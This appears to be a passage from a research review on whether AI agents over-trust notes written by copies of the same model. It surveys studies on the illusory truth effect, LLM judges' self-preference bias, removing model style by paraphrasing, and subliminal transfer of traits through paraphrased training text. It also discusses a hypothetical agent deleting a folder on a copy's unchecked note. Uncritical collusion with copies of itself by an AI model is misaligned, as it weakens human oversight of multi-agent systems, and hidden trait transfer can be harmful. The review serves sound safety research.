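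Few people could have done better, because the researchers chose claims that are hard to judge from memory and participants could not look anything up. An agent reading the deletion note can inspect the folder, but none of these experiments measured whether a warning makes people check.

A warning given at the moment of judgement seems to need to be stronger to work. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, explained the illusory truth effect to participants and asked them to resist it. In the first experiment, they advised participants to consider whether they had already seen a statement during the study. The warning did not significantly reduce the effect, perhaps because many participants did not follow this advice. Only 17 of the 31 warned participants reported following it, while others relied on plausibility or thought for longer. In the second experiment, the researchers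 added comprehension questions about the warning and reminders during the task. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe this evidence as modest.

The doctoral thesis *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion* (Calio, 2019) combined an explicit warning with a substantial financial reward for accurate judgements. The illusory truth effect again became smaller but did not disappear. Calio then used a statistical model that separates judgements based on knowledge, ease of processing and guessing. Warned people relied less often on ease of processing, which is a bad reason to believe a claim, but they did not retrieve more knowledge or guess differently.

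The meta-analysis is less encouraging about warnings than these experiments. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 with a warning before reading and 0.44 without one. With and without a warning before judging, the averages were 0.38 and 0.37. Neither difference was reliable after they adjusted for other features of the studies. They suggest that a warning adds little in the many studies that also ask people to judge truth on first reading. They also had to estimate much of their data on warnings statistically, because they could establish whether there had been a warning before reading for only 204 of the 366 measurements, and before judging for only 107.

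Jalbert and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether an early warning can work, because they randomly assigned people to conditions and kept everything else the same. But they come from one research group and used one kind of material, and the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect an equally large benefit elsewhere.

### Judging at once, and marking particular claims

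Asking people to judge a claim when they first read it has a stronger record than giving them a general warning. In studies that did this, repetition had an effect of only 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The effect was 0.47 when people only read the claims and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as sorting them by topic. The protection seems to fade after about two days. It may also depend on what the reader knows, since Jalbert and colleagues report that Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) found that checking claims at first reading protected people from false ones only if they had the relevant knowledge.

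A general warning says that something may be wrong somewhere. More specific notices tell the reader which claims to doubt, and some of them do far more. The supplement by Ye and colleagues breaks the results down by type of notice:

| Notice that a claim is false | Effect of repetition | Number of measurements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 287 |
| "False" label on the claim | 0.27 | 5 |
| Doubtful phrasing, such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | 10 |
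| Source known to be unreliable | −0.21 | 16 |
| Correction straight after the reader's judgement | −0.58 | 2 |
| Correction later, before the final rating | −0.90 | 7 |

A negative number means that people rated repeated claims as less true than new ones. The strong result for unreliable sources may not carry over to notes between agents, because the notice in these experiments was accurate and decisive. Participants learned, for instance, that everything one voice said was false. A developer seldom knows that about an agent, whose notes are mostly correct. The results also rest on few measurements, and Ye and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them.

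Selective labels can also backfire. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (*The Implied Truth Effect*, 2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate. By the same logic, a system that flags only the notes it finds suspicious might raise a reader's trust in all the others, including those nobody has examined.

### Does repetition persuade language models?

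In 2023, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues published the first direct test on a language model, adapting the classic experiment for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn. The model rated repeated statements as truer, much as people do, but its ratings of how interesting, important or positive they were did not change significantly. This pattern points to something more specific than the mere exposure effect, which is people's tendency to like things more after repeated contact.

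Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tried this on four small, newer models. Each model played a social media user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts each and could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in every feed. Then, in the same conversation, the model rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers used 100 statements, many different feeds and four kinds of rating, and collected about 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much repetition changed the average rating.

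| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret these results as four different patterns. They think Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than any others. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which they interpret as a mere exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose very slightly while its other ratings fell. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and slightly lowered its interest ratings.

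Gemma and Qwen both moved about a full point towards believing the repeated statement, so the distinction between them matters little for someone designing a safeguard. Their difference from GPT-5-nano matters much more, because a measure against the illusory truth effect would have something to correct in Gemma and Qwen but not in GPT-5-nano. It is unclear whether size or model family explains the pattern, and the study did not include large models or any specialised for long reasoning.

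The rises may also have another explanation, because the model's reactions to the feeds stayed in the conversation when it gave its ratings. If it had shared or praised the repeated post, a high rating might reflect consistency with its own earlier turns rather than the repetition. The rest of the feed also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements for about 24%. Repetition, the type of rating and the choice of model together explained only 6.4%.

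A model that resists repetition can still be swayed by arguments and new information. Bouleimen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Geng and colleagues that measured a 54.7% shift in the stated beliefs of GPT-5, a larger relative of GPT-5-nano, after ten rounds of discussion.

The models were more consistent than people. Their ratings barely changed when the researchers reran an identical simulation, even at settings that normally make output more varied. In people, Calio and colleagues found that the size of a person's effect in one session barely predicted its size a week later, though they think the measurements were too unreliable to settle whether people really differ. A developer can therefore test a particular model for the effect, and if the model shows it, its copies probably will too.

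### Where the analogy breaks

The human experiments on repetition only partly match the problem of copies. In the running example, the agent reads the deletion note only once, so if the note seems familiar, that is because the agent would have written something similar. The experiments fit better when several copies write the same claim in a shared log and a later copy reads all the entries.

Psychologists can make a text harder for people to read by printing it in pale grey italics, without changing any words. This doesn't work on a model that receives text as tokens, because the font isn't part of its input. A developer who wants to make a text harder for the model must change the words, by using rarer synonyms, odd grammar or spelling mistakes. These changes can also alter the meaning, so if the model then judges the text differently, the cause may be the new content rather than the difficulty.

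Odd wording doesn't automatically make a language model put in extra effort either. People spent about three seconds longer on hard-to-read problems, though this didn't help them. A standard language model does the same amount of computation for each token, however surprising the token is. To think longer, it has to write more reasoning or take another step, such as listing the folder's contents. Odd wording might trigger that, but the human experiments give no reason to expect it.

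Low perplexity also differs from the feeling of ease in fluency theory, where a person has an experience while reading, misjudges where it comes from and treats it as evidence. Perplexity is only a calculated score, and a model could favour predictable text without any such experience. Calio's results suggest that warned people trust their sense of ease less. A model may have no such sense. If so, a warning would have to work on it in some other way, for instance by changing which instructions it follows.

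The timing of a warning also works differently for a model. Jalbert and colleagues' early warning worked because it reached people before they had taken in the claims, whereas the late warning came when the claims were already in memory. An agent usually has both the warning and the complete note in front of it when it decides. Their order could still matter, because most language models process text from start to finish. A warning above the note can influence how the model processes the note, while a warning below it can influence only what comes afterwards. Developers therefore have a reason to try both positions, but they can't tell from this which will work better.

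## Does rewording a model's text make the same model judge it more critically?

Rewording a model's own answer makes that model somewhat more willing to reject it. In a test where judges chose between their own wrong answer and another model's right one, replacing two words of the wrong answer raised four judges' shares of correct verdicts by three to seven percentage points. Three of the four still chose their own answer about two thirds of the time. When a judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own words, its bias toward its own answer grew, probably because it then chose whichever claim it agreed with. In nearly all of these experiments, the judge chose between two answers rather than evaluating a single note.

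### A reading test with known answers

Most of the evidence comes from Mahbub and Feng, who used 2,086 questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average 4,200 words. Each question has four options and a correct answer chosen by human annotators. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered each question by choosing an option and giving a short reason.

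*Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer a question about how a ship found its way through an alien cosmos in the science-fiction story "The Starbusters". One model answered that the crew calculated the route, and pointed to their efforts to plot a course. The other answered that they sighted alien stars, and claimed that the text mentions this. The judge receives the story, the question and both answers, and must reply with only "1" or "2". It cannot reason in writing first, but it has access to the evidence in the story, just as the agent reading the deletion note has access to the folder.

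Every model also served as a judge. Mahbub and Feng showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and dropped the verdict if its choice changed. They kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of its comparisons with other models, but it had really won 66%. The weaker models underrated themselves. The researchers then examined only the harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. A judge that fails to pick the competitor's answer in these cases shows harmful self-preference, so its accuracy and its rate of harmful self-preference add up to 100%. The three larger models were much less accurate on these cases than overall. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate than both Llama-4 models on the harmful cases.

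Some of this would have happened with any wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading test, replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were 6.5 and 7.6 points less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for someone else's, while Llama-4-Scout was 6.5 points more likely to vote for its own. Llama-4-Scout's excess was between 5.8 and 8.0 points against each of four competitors, although its raw rate of voting for itself ranged from 25% to 53%. Familiar style can account for at most that excess, so changing the style could reduce this judge's votes for itself by only a few points. Roytburg and colleagues did not apply the control to DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-4-Maverick as judges, and they report no results for reworded answers.

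### Does the judge recognise its answer or agree with it?

Mahbub and Feng expected rewording to work by hiding authorship. To check the premise, they asked each judge, in a separate prompt, which of the two answers it had written. In the harmful cases, the answer a judge claimed as its own and the answer it chose as correct correlated at 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.65) over more than 6,600 verdicts. If judges had claimed their own answer half the time and preferred it half the time, this correlation would mean that the two choices matched in about 81% of cases.

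A judge might favour an answer because it recognises it as its own. But it might also answer both questions by picking the option it believes is correct. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, cite a 2024 test of ten models by Davidson and colleagues, who saw no reliable sign that models can recognise their own output. When a model did seem to succeed, Davidson and colleagues thought it had simply chosen whichever answer it considered better. If that happened here, the correlation would be high even if no judge could recognise its own writing.

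*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link when judges check outputs against a list of criteria. Self-preference was clearly higher for outputs the judge attributed to itself, especially in programming. Again, the judge may favor work because it recognizes it as its own, or it may claim work because it thinks the work is good.

### Replacing two words

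The synonym test changes the wording and leaves the claim alone. It has four steps:

1. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not one of the judges, receives the question and the judge's answer.
2. It selects two words from the reason, avoiding words that appear in the question and very common words such as "the", and proposes a synonym for each.
3. The synonyms replace the originals. The chosen option and the competitor's answer stay as they were.
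4. The judge compares the two answers again. In a separate prompt, it says which one it wrote.

The idea comes from software that detects machine-written text. Some detectors make small changes to a passage and measure how much its perplexity changes. If it changes a lot, the model used to measure it probably wrote the passage. Mahbub and Feng reasoned that a judge's recognition of its own text might be just as sensitive to small changes, though they did not measure perplexity themselves.

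After the swap, the five judges identified their own answers less often, and the stronger ones changed most. They also chose the competitor's right answer more often. Mahbub and Feng then repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts in harmful cases, before | After | Own answer identified, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.78% | 33.52% | 8.28% | 7.11% |
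| Kimi-K2 | 28.84% | 32.18% | 66.99% | 65.89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.28% | 31.43% | 76.23% | 72.94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% | 63.94% | 46.17% | 42.84% |

The drops in self-recognition are small, between one and three and a half points, and do not match the gains in accuracy. Mistral-Small gained the most, yet it had hardly ever identified its own answers before the rewording. It also preferred its own wrong answers in 73% of harmful cases, and an ability to identify them as its own can't explain that preference. Familiar phrasing could still influence a judge that cannot identify the author, as the perplexity hypothesis proposes, but so could simple agreement with the answer.

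The order control may also inflate the gains. Suppose a judge gives stable verdicts on 100 harmful cases, 27 right and 73 wrong. If the synonyms make 20 of the wrong verdicts depend on the order, the control drops those cases. Accuracy then rises from 27% to 34% (27 out of 80) with no more correct verdicts than before. This rise of 7 points is about the size of Mistral-Small's gain. An inconsistent judge is better than a consistently wrong one, but an agent whose verdict on the deletion note is inconsistent may still delete the folder.

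### Did the synonyms just make the answer worse?

A clumsy synonym could make an answer worse, which would justify the judge's lower preference for it. To test this, Mahbub and Feng showed the same pairs of answers, with and without synonyms, to judges that had written neither answer. Every judge changed its preferences significantly more when the reworded answer was its own. OpenAI's o3, used in place of a human rater, also found that the synonyms had little effect on quality.

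They then hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their reworded versions. Five people saw each pair, in random order and without knowing which version was the original. Their 2,500 judgements showed no detectable difference in quality.

These checks make quality loss an unlikely explanation, but the comparison with outside judges does not hold difficulty constant. In a harmful case, the judge has by definition answered the question wrongly. An outside judge may know the right answer and so have little reason to change its verdict when two words are replaced with synonyms. The missing test would combine the two studies by rewording another model's wrong answer to a question that the judge also got wrong. If accuracy rose by as much as it does when the judge's own answer is reworded, the gain would come from synonyms swaying an uncertain judge, regardless of who wrote the answer.

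### What happens when the judge was right

A safeguard cannot know in advance which texts are wrong, so it has to reword the good ones too. Mahbub and Feng therefore made the same two-word changes in cases where the judge's own answer was the correct one, and calculated the change in accuracy over both kinds of case:

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
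| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six judges improved, three got worse, and the median change was about half a point. Mahbub and Feng consider rewording a stable method, and gentler than steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activations.

The loss for DeepSeek-V3 matters because it is the kind of judge the method should help, a strong model that clings to its own mistakes. Its good record works against it here. Let $w$ be the share of cases in which the judge's own answer is right, $h$ the share of harmful cases that rewording corrects, and $l$ the share of the other cases that it spoils. Then

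$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - w)\,h - w\,l$$

DeepSeek-V3's answer was correct in about 66% of cases, so $h$ must be nearly twice $l$ for rewording to break even. A measure that only makes the judge trust its own answers slightly less, whether they are right or wrong, will make a strong judge less accurate. Most notes in a team of capable agents are correct, so making agents trust them less will also reduce accuracy, unless the reader checks the notes instead of simply disbelieving them.

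Llama-3.1-8B's large gain is also puzzling, because Roytburg and colleagues found that this model judges its own wrong answers more harshly than other models' wrong answers. It therefore had no self-preference that the synonyms could remove. The gain probably came from something else, perhaps a change in which verdicts passed the order control.

### Stronger edits

If two synonyms help a little, a more thorough disguise might help more. Mahbub and Feng also tried replacing four words, adding spelling errors, and using Tarot, a system for disguising who wrote a text while keeping it useful (Loiseau et al., 2025). They rated each method by the ratio of the shift in judges' preferences about their own answers to the shift in outside judges' preferences. If a method moves verdicts by ten points on a judge's own answers and by two points on other models' answers, the ratio is five. A ratio near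 one suggests that the edit simply changed the text for every reader.

Feng concludes that some methods of hiding authorship do not help, and that researchers need to better understand how models recognise themselves. Even a high ratio shows only that an edit acts mainly on the judge's own text, not that the new verdicts are more often right.

### When the judge rewrites its competitor

Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove the difference in style entirely. They had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own words, and they expected self-preference to fall further.

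Making both answers sound alike increased the judges' self-preference. Judges became less accurate in the harmful cases, where their own answer was wrong, and better at identifying which answer had originally been theirs. The researchers attribute this to shared belief, because once the style is the same, the judge picks the answer whose claim it agrees with, even when that answer is wrong.

The rise in self-recognition supports this. If judges identified their own answers by style, giving both answers the same style should have made the task harder. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that judges simply like predictable text, because the paraphrase put the competitor's right answer in the judge's own wording, which should have made it more attractive.

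But the paraphrase may have weakened the competitor's argument. A model that rewrites an argument for a conclusion it rejects could drop the strongest detail or add a hedge. The outside judges and human raters had checked the synonym replacements, which were much less likely to cause such damage. Showing the original and paraphrased answers to a judge that wrote neither would test whether the paraphrase had made the right answer less convincing in general.

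Mahbub and Feng also ran their test with swapped explanations, so that the answer the judge believed was no longer the one explained in its own style. In the example from "The Starbusters", a judge that had chosen "sight alien stars" would see that option with the competitor's explanation, and "calculate the route" with an explanation written by the judge itself.

The three stronger judges became more inclined to choose the competitor's correct option when the explanation was their own. The two weaker judges became less accurate, because the competitor's explanation made their original wrong option more convincing. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models favour their own writing, sometimes even when it contradicts their original choice. In most cases, however, the stronger judges kept their original choice, so their belief about the answer usually outweighed their preference for their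 own style.

The quality of the explanations could produce the same pattern without any self-recognition. Stronger models presumably write better arguments, so moving a strong judge's argument to the correct option would help that option, and moving a strong competitor's argument to a weak judge's wrong option would help the wrong one. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length.

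Other evidence suggests that agreement matters most when the texts make different claims. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Models chose descriptions by a copy of themselves only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted (confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The figure was 14.8 points in a smaller experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answering a question chose between a retrieved passage and a generated one. Żatuchin notes that a passage a model generates for itself restates what it already believes, so that experiment can't separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text it agrees with. Models favoured text from other models in the same family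 nearly as much, which also fits an explanation based on similar beliefs.

Shared belief evidently does not produce a bias in every task. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges rated models' selections, so there was no writing style to recognise. Each model had a distinct pattern of selections, and agreement with its own selections should have led it to favour them. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, no significant self-preference remained.

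### The safeguard moves text the other way

The reversal isn't necessarily a reason to avoid paraphrasers, because the experiment moved another model's text towards the judge's style. A safeguard would use a different model or a fixed set of rules to move a copy's text away from that style. The synonym test did move text away from the judge's style, and self-preference fell.

The explanation carries over. If judges fall back on agreement once style no longer distinguishes the answers, they will do so whichever way the style has changed. A copy that assumes test folders hold duplicates will still agree with a reworded deletion note. The experiment suggests that rewording might leave most of the copy's trust in place, but gives no reason to think it would increase that trust.

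It does give a reason not to use another instance of the reader's model as the paraphraser. That would put every note, including those from other models, into the reader's own style. A team might do this by accident if one of its agents routinely summarises everyone's notes for the others.

### Restyling code

Mahbub and Feng also tested programs, whose style can change more without changing their meaning. They took short Python programs written by two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, that had failed where a competitor's program had succeeded. Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote the code in a different idiom, for instance by replacing step-by-step instructions with a more compact expression, but left the comments unchanged. The researchers ran each problem's tests and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output had changed.

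Each judge was paired with six competitors. Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve pairings and stayed the same in four. The largest increase, from 22.73% to 54.55%, was for Llama-3.3-70B against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Self-recognition fell in seven pairings, rose in two and did not change in three.

The percentages fit very small samples, of about 6 to 43 programs per group, so an increase from 66.67% to 83.33% is probably one more correct verdict out of six. Across all groups, the percentages imply that Llama-3.3-70B gave roughly 32 correct verdicts out of 106 before restyling and 48 out of 105 afterwards. The corresponding totals for Llama-3.1-70B are about 40 out of 152 and 46 out of 149, a difference that could easily be chance.

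Barkhordar and Thapa's experiment is cleaner because a program, not a model, does the rewriting. The program removes comments, documentation and type annotations, gives local variables neutral names and standardises the layout. It makes these changes to both solutions in a pair, and each solution passed the same tests afterwards as before. Judges then picked the better solution, with instructions to put correctness first and disregard comments and formatting.

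Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written neither, chose Claude Haiku's in 63.4%. The difference of 11.8 points estimates Claude Haiku's self-preference, and after normalisation it was −1.1. The original preference seems to have been mostly for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a documentation string (a short description inside the program), Claude Haiku chose that solution 84% of the time, and it did so 76% of the time when judging two other models' code.

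This was the only clear self-preference Barkhordar and Thapa found in the four pairs of models they tested, so normalisation had little else to remove. The preference was just as strong when both solutions passed or both failed. Removing it makes a judge fairer between equally good programs but doesn't necessarily make it better at finding bugs.

### A paraphraser from outside

*Beyond the Surface* is the closest test of the proposed safeguard. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite responses in an "attractive" or a humorous style before other models judged them. They checked that the rewriting had little effect on meaning, and they removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel that supplied the reference verdicts. Self-preference decreased in both styles. The two reported scores were 1.4% and 7.2% after the attractive rewrite, and 1.2% and 5.9% after the humorous one. Żatuchin summarises the reduction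 as a third to a half. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining self-preference may come from the content.

Like judge paraphrasing, this rewriting gave both responses the same style, but self-preference fell, whereas Mahbub and Feng had seen it rise. The choice of paraphraser may explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V3 had written neither response and put both into a style that belonged to neither model. The tasks may also matter. In a multiple-choice test, a judge can see which option it agrees with, however the answer is worded. Open-ended responses often differ less in what they claim than in how they put it, so more of the judge's preference can come from style, which rewording can remove. A note between agents can resemble a multiple-choice option, as "Deleting it is safe" does, or an open-ended response, as a long progress report does.

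An outside paraphraser also adds its own style, which may be more persuasive than the one it replaces. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time. The choice depended far more on which model wrote the description than on whether the reader was a copy of the writer. Rewriting a note with a model whose prose appeals to all the others could therefore make the note more convincing, even though it no longer resembles the reader's own writing. This would fit Becker and colleagues' study, in which false passages did, if anything, slightly more damage after GPT-OSS paraphrased them.

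## Can a model's style be removed or randomised?

Paraphrasing a model's text weakens its style but doesn't remove it. A trained classifier could still tell which of five models had written a text 91% of the time after another model had paraphrased it, partly because the models' texts differ in content as well as wording. Raising the sampling temperature barely changes a model's style, while style instructions and further training can change it more. No published study seems to have tested whether any of these methods makes a model's copies less likely to recognise or accept its text.

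### How much there is to remove

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, put the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It named the right source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

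| Change to the texts | Correct source named |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and other special characters removed | 95.1% |
| Words also put in random order | 88.9% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph by another model | 58.1% |
| Only the formatting kept, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys the sentences but keeps the vocabulary, which is distinctive. GPT-4o often writes "certainly" and "such as", and Claude "based on". A paraphrase replaces much of the vocabulary but keeps the message, and the classifier still identifies the model well. GPT-4o tends to add background and detail where Claude keeps to the essentials, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. This slightly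 overstates the result, since a paraphrase can also keep the order of the points and the layout.

Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, came closer to isolating content. They had three models describe the same images and reduced each description to a list of keywords. From the keywords alone, a classifier named the right model 92.9% of the time. The details a model includes are evidently a large part of its signature. This applies to the deletion note too, because another instance might also have mentioned that the folder held only copies. A paraphraser can't remove that detail without changing the note's content.

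Notes between agents probably carry less of a signature than these figures suggest. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Their classifier identified the model for 81.4% of the original texts, 71.9% after a full paraphrase, and 55.9% when they also cut the first and last words and removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation. But accuracy depended heavily on the task. When they trained the classifier on other sets of prompts, it identified 95% of the responses giving arguments or advice, but only 36% of those rewriting a supplied passage and 39% of those combining supplied notes. Those two tasks leave a model little freedom, as does reporting the contents of a folder. Short texts were also harder to identify. With the strongest alterations, accuracy on 50 words of text was only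 22% to 27%, and the deletion note has 11 words.

A classifier trains on thousands of labelled examples, an advantage that a copy of the model lacks. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could hardly recognise their own summaries when shown them one at a time. A high classifier score therefore shows that a stylistic signature exists, but not that a copy detects it. Predictable text might still influence a copy that doesn't detect the signature.

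### Sampling temperature

The cheapest way to vary a model's style is to change the sampling setting called temperature. If a model gives token $i$ the probability $p(i)$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the probability is

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "delete" a probability of 80%, "remove" 16% and "erase" 4%. At temperature 2 these become 60%, 27% and 13%, and at temperature 0.5 they become 96%, 4% and 0.2%. The order stays the same at every temperature, so "delete" is always the most likely word.

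This may be why temperature has so little measurable effect on style. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five temperatures, from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B had used to write a response. It was right 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used the same model to test how well simple features, such as variety of vocabulary, separate machine-written from human text. Accuracy fell only from 82.2% at temperature 0.3 to 79.5% at 1.0. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style in either of the two languages it covered, though it notes that temperature can affect meaning.

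Higher temperatures don't make the responses very diverse either. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored every pair for similarity, where values near 1 mean the texts are almost the same in wording and meaning. At temperature 1.0, the average similarity between a model's responses to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. At temperature 2.0, with a filter to exclude very unlikely tokens, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

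Temperature could still affect a reader that favours predictable text. In the invented example, a copy that scores the writer's word choices using the original probabilities would find an average perplexity of about 1.8 if the writer used temperature 1, and 2.9 if it used temperature 2. The higher temperature makes the words less predictable, even though the original probabilities have not changed. No one appears to have tested whether copies recognise high-temperature text less often or check it more carefully. A higher temperature also adds randomness to every token in a note, including the file paths.

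### Style and persona instructions

A developer can also give each instance an instruction picked at random from a list, such as "write tersely" or "write like a cautious engineer". Unlike temperature, an instruction can change which word is most likely, so "erase" might become more likely than "delete". The reader doesn't normally have the writer's instruction in its context, so the text should be less predictable to it.

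Simple instructions leave most of a model's stylistic signature in place. Sun and colleagues told four small models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, or in plain text without formatting. A classifier's accuracy at identifying which model wrote a response fell from 96.3% to 93.0% with the length limit and 91.4% with plain text. But all four models received the same instruction, which would tend to make them more alike. Testing whether random instructions make copies of one model write differently from each other would require a different experiment.

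In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, with and without additions to the prompt. The most effective addition told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. They measured variety by effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of texts varies in. With the poet prompt, the average effective rank within a single model rose from 17.4 to 28.9. But when another model sorted the metaphors by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Many metaphors could not be sorted, so this count is rough. If the pattern holds for notes, a persona would change the wording of a copy's assumption about test folders more than the assumption itself.

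The most detailed example of such a method is in *PersonaFactory* (2026), a paper on training data. A model replies in a style from a fixed set, under a rule to keep every necessary fact, step and number and to invent nothing for the sake of style. Notes between agents would need the same rule. Random styles may make text less suitable for its reader, since a style matched to the user beat a random one by 60.0% to 39.9% in a comparison of which reply suited the user better. The other reported tests measure how well the replies keep their content and follow instructions, but not whether a copy of the model would recognise or accept them. No test of random style instructions as a safeguard seems to exist.

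### Different fine-tunes

Further training changes a model's weights, and therefore its probabilities in every context, so it can change the model's style almost completely. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on responses by Llama and another on responses by Gemma, and a classifier could then tell the two apart 98.9% of the time. Training can also make different models write more alike. When they trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same dialogues by ChatGPT, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

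Training a model for some other purpose changes its style much less. Modarres and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics problems with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A classifier could tell the new versions from the originals about 58% to 70% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. To make instances write differently, a developer would therefore have to train them on differently written text, which might also change their abilities and beliefs.

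Nobody appears to have tested whether fine-tuned versions of one model become more critical of each other's text. Żatuchin's finding that models favour text from their own family almost as much as their own gives some reason to doubt that they would. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries better, whereas a safeguard would need models to recognise their own text less well.

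### Who does the paraphrasing

A paraphraser tends to choose words to which it assigns high probability, so its output moves towards its own style. Another instance of the reader's model is therefore a poor choice of paraphraser. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, found that when a model was told to reword its own summaries in a different model's style, classifiers still attributed about 75% to 88% of them to the model that wrote them.

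A paraphraser from another family avoids this, though it may keep much of the original style. In Modarres and colleagues' experiment, rewording a third of the sentences lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.4% to 77.9%, and rewording all of them lowered it to 71.9%. A single outside paraphraser also gives all notes the same style instead of randomising it, and readers might come to find that style familiar as the notes accumulate in their context. Rotating among several paraphrasers would avoid that, but each one adds a risk of distorting a path or dropping a qualification.

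### Training on a paraphrase and reading one

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is another reason to care who does the paraphrasing. It occurs when a model picks up a trait by training on text written by another model with that trait, even though the text is unrelated to the trait.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, showed that a model can pass a preference to another copy of itself through faithful paraphrases. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with dolphins. The researchers then trained a fresh copy on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked for its favourite animal. It chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often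 than a copy trained on paraphrases by an unbiased instance.

The effect varied between traits. It was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, while the difference for owls could have been chance. The effect occurred even when the text contradicted the preference. When the dolphin-loving copy paraphrased insults about dolphins, training on the result still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

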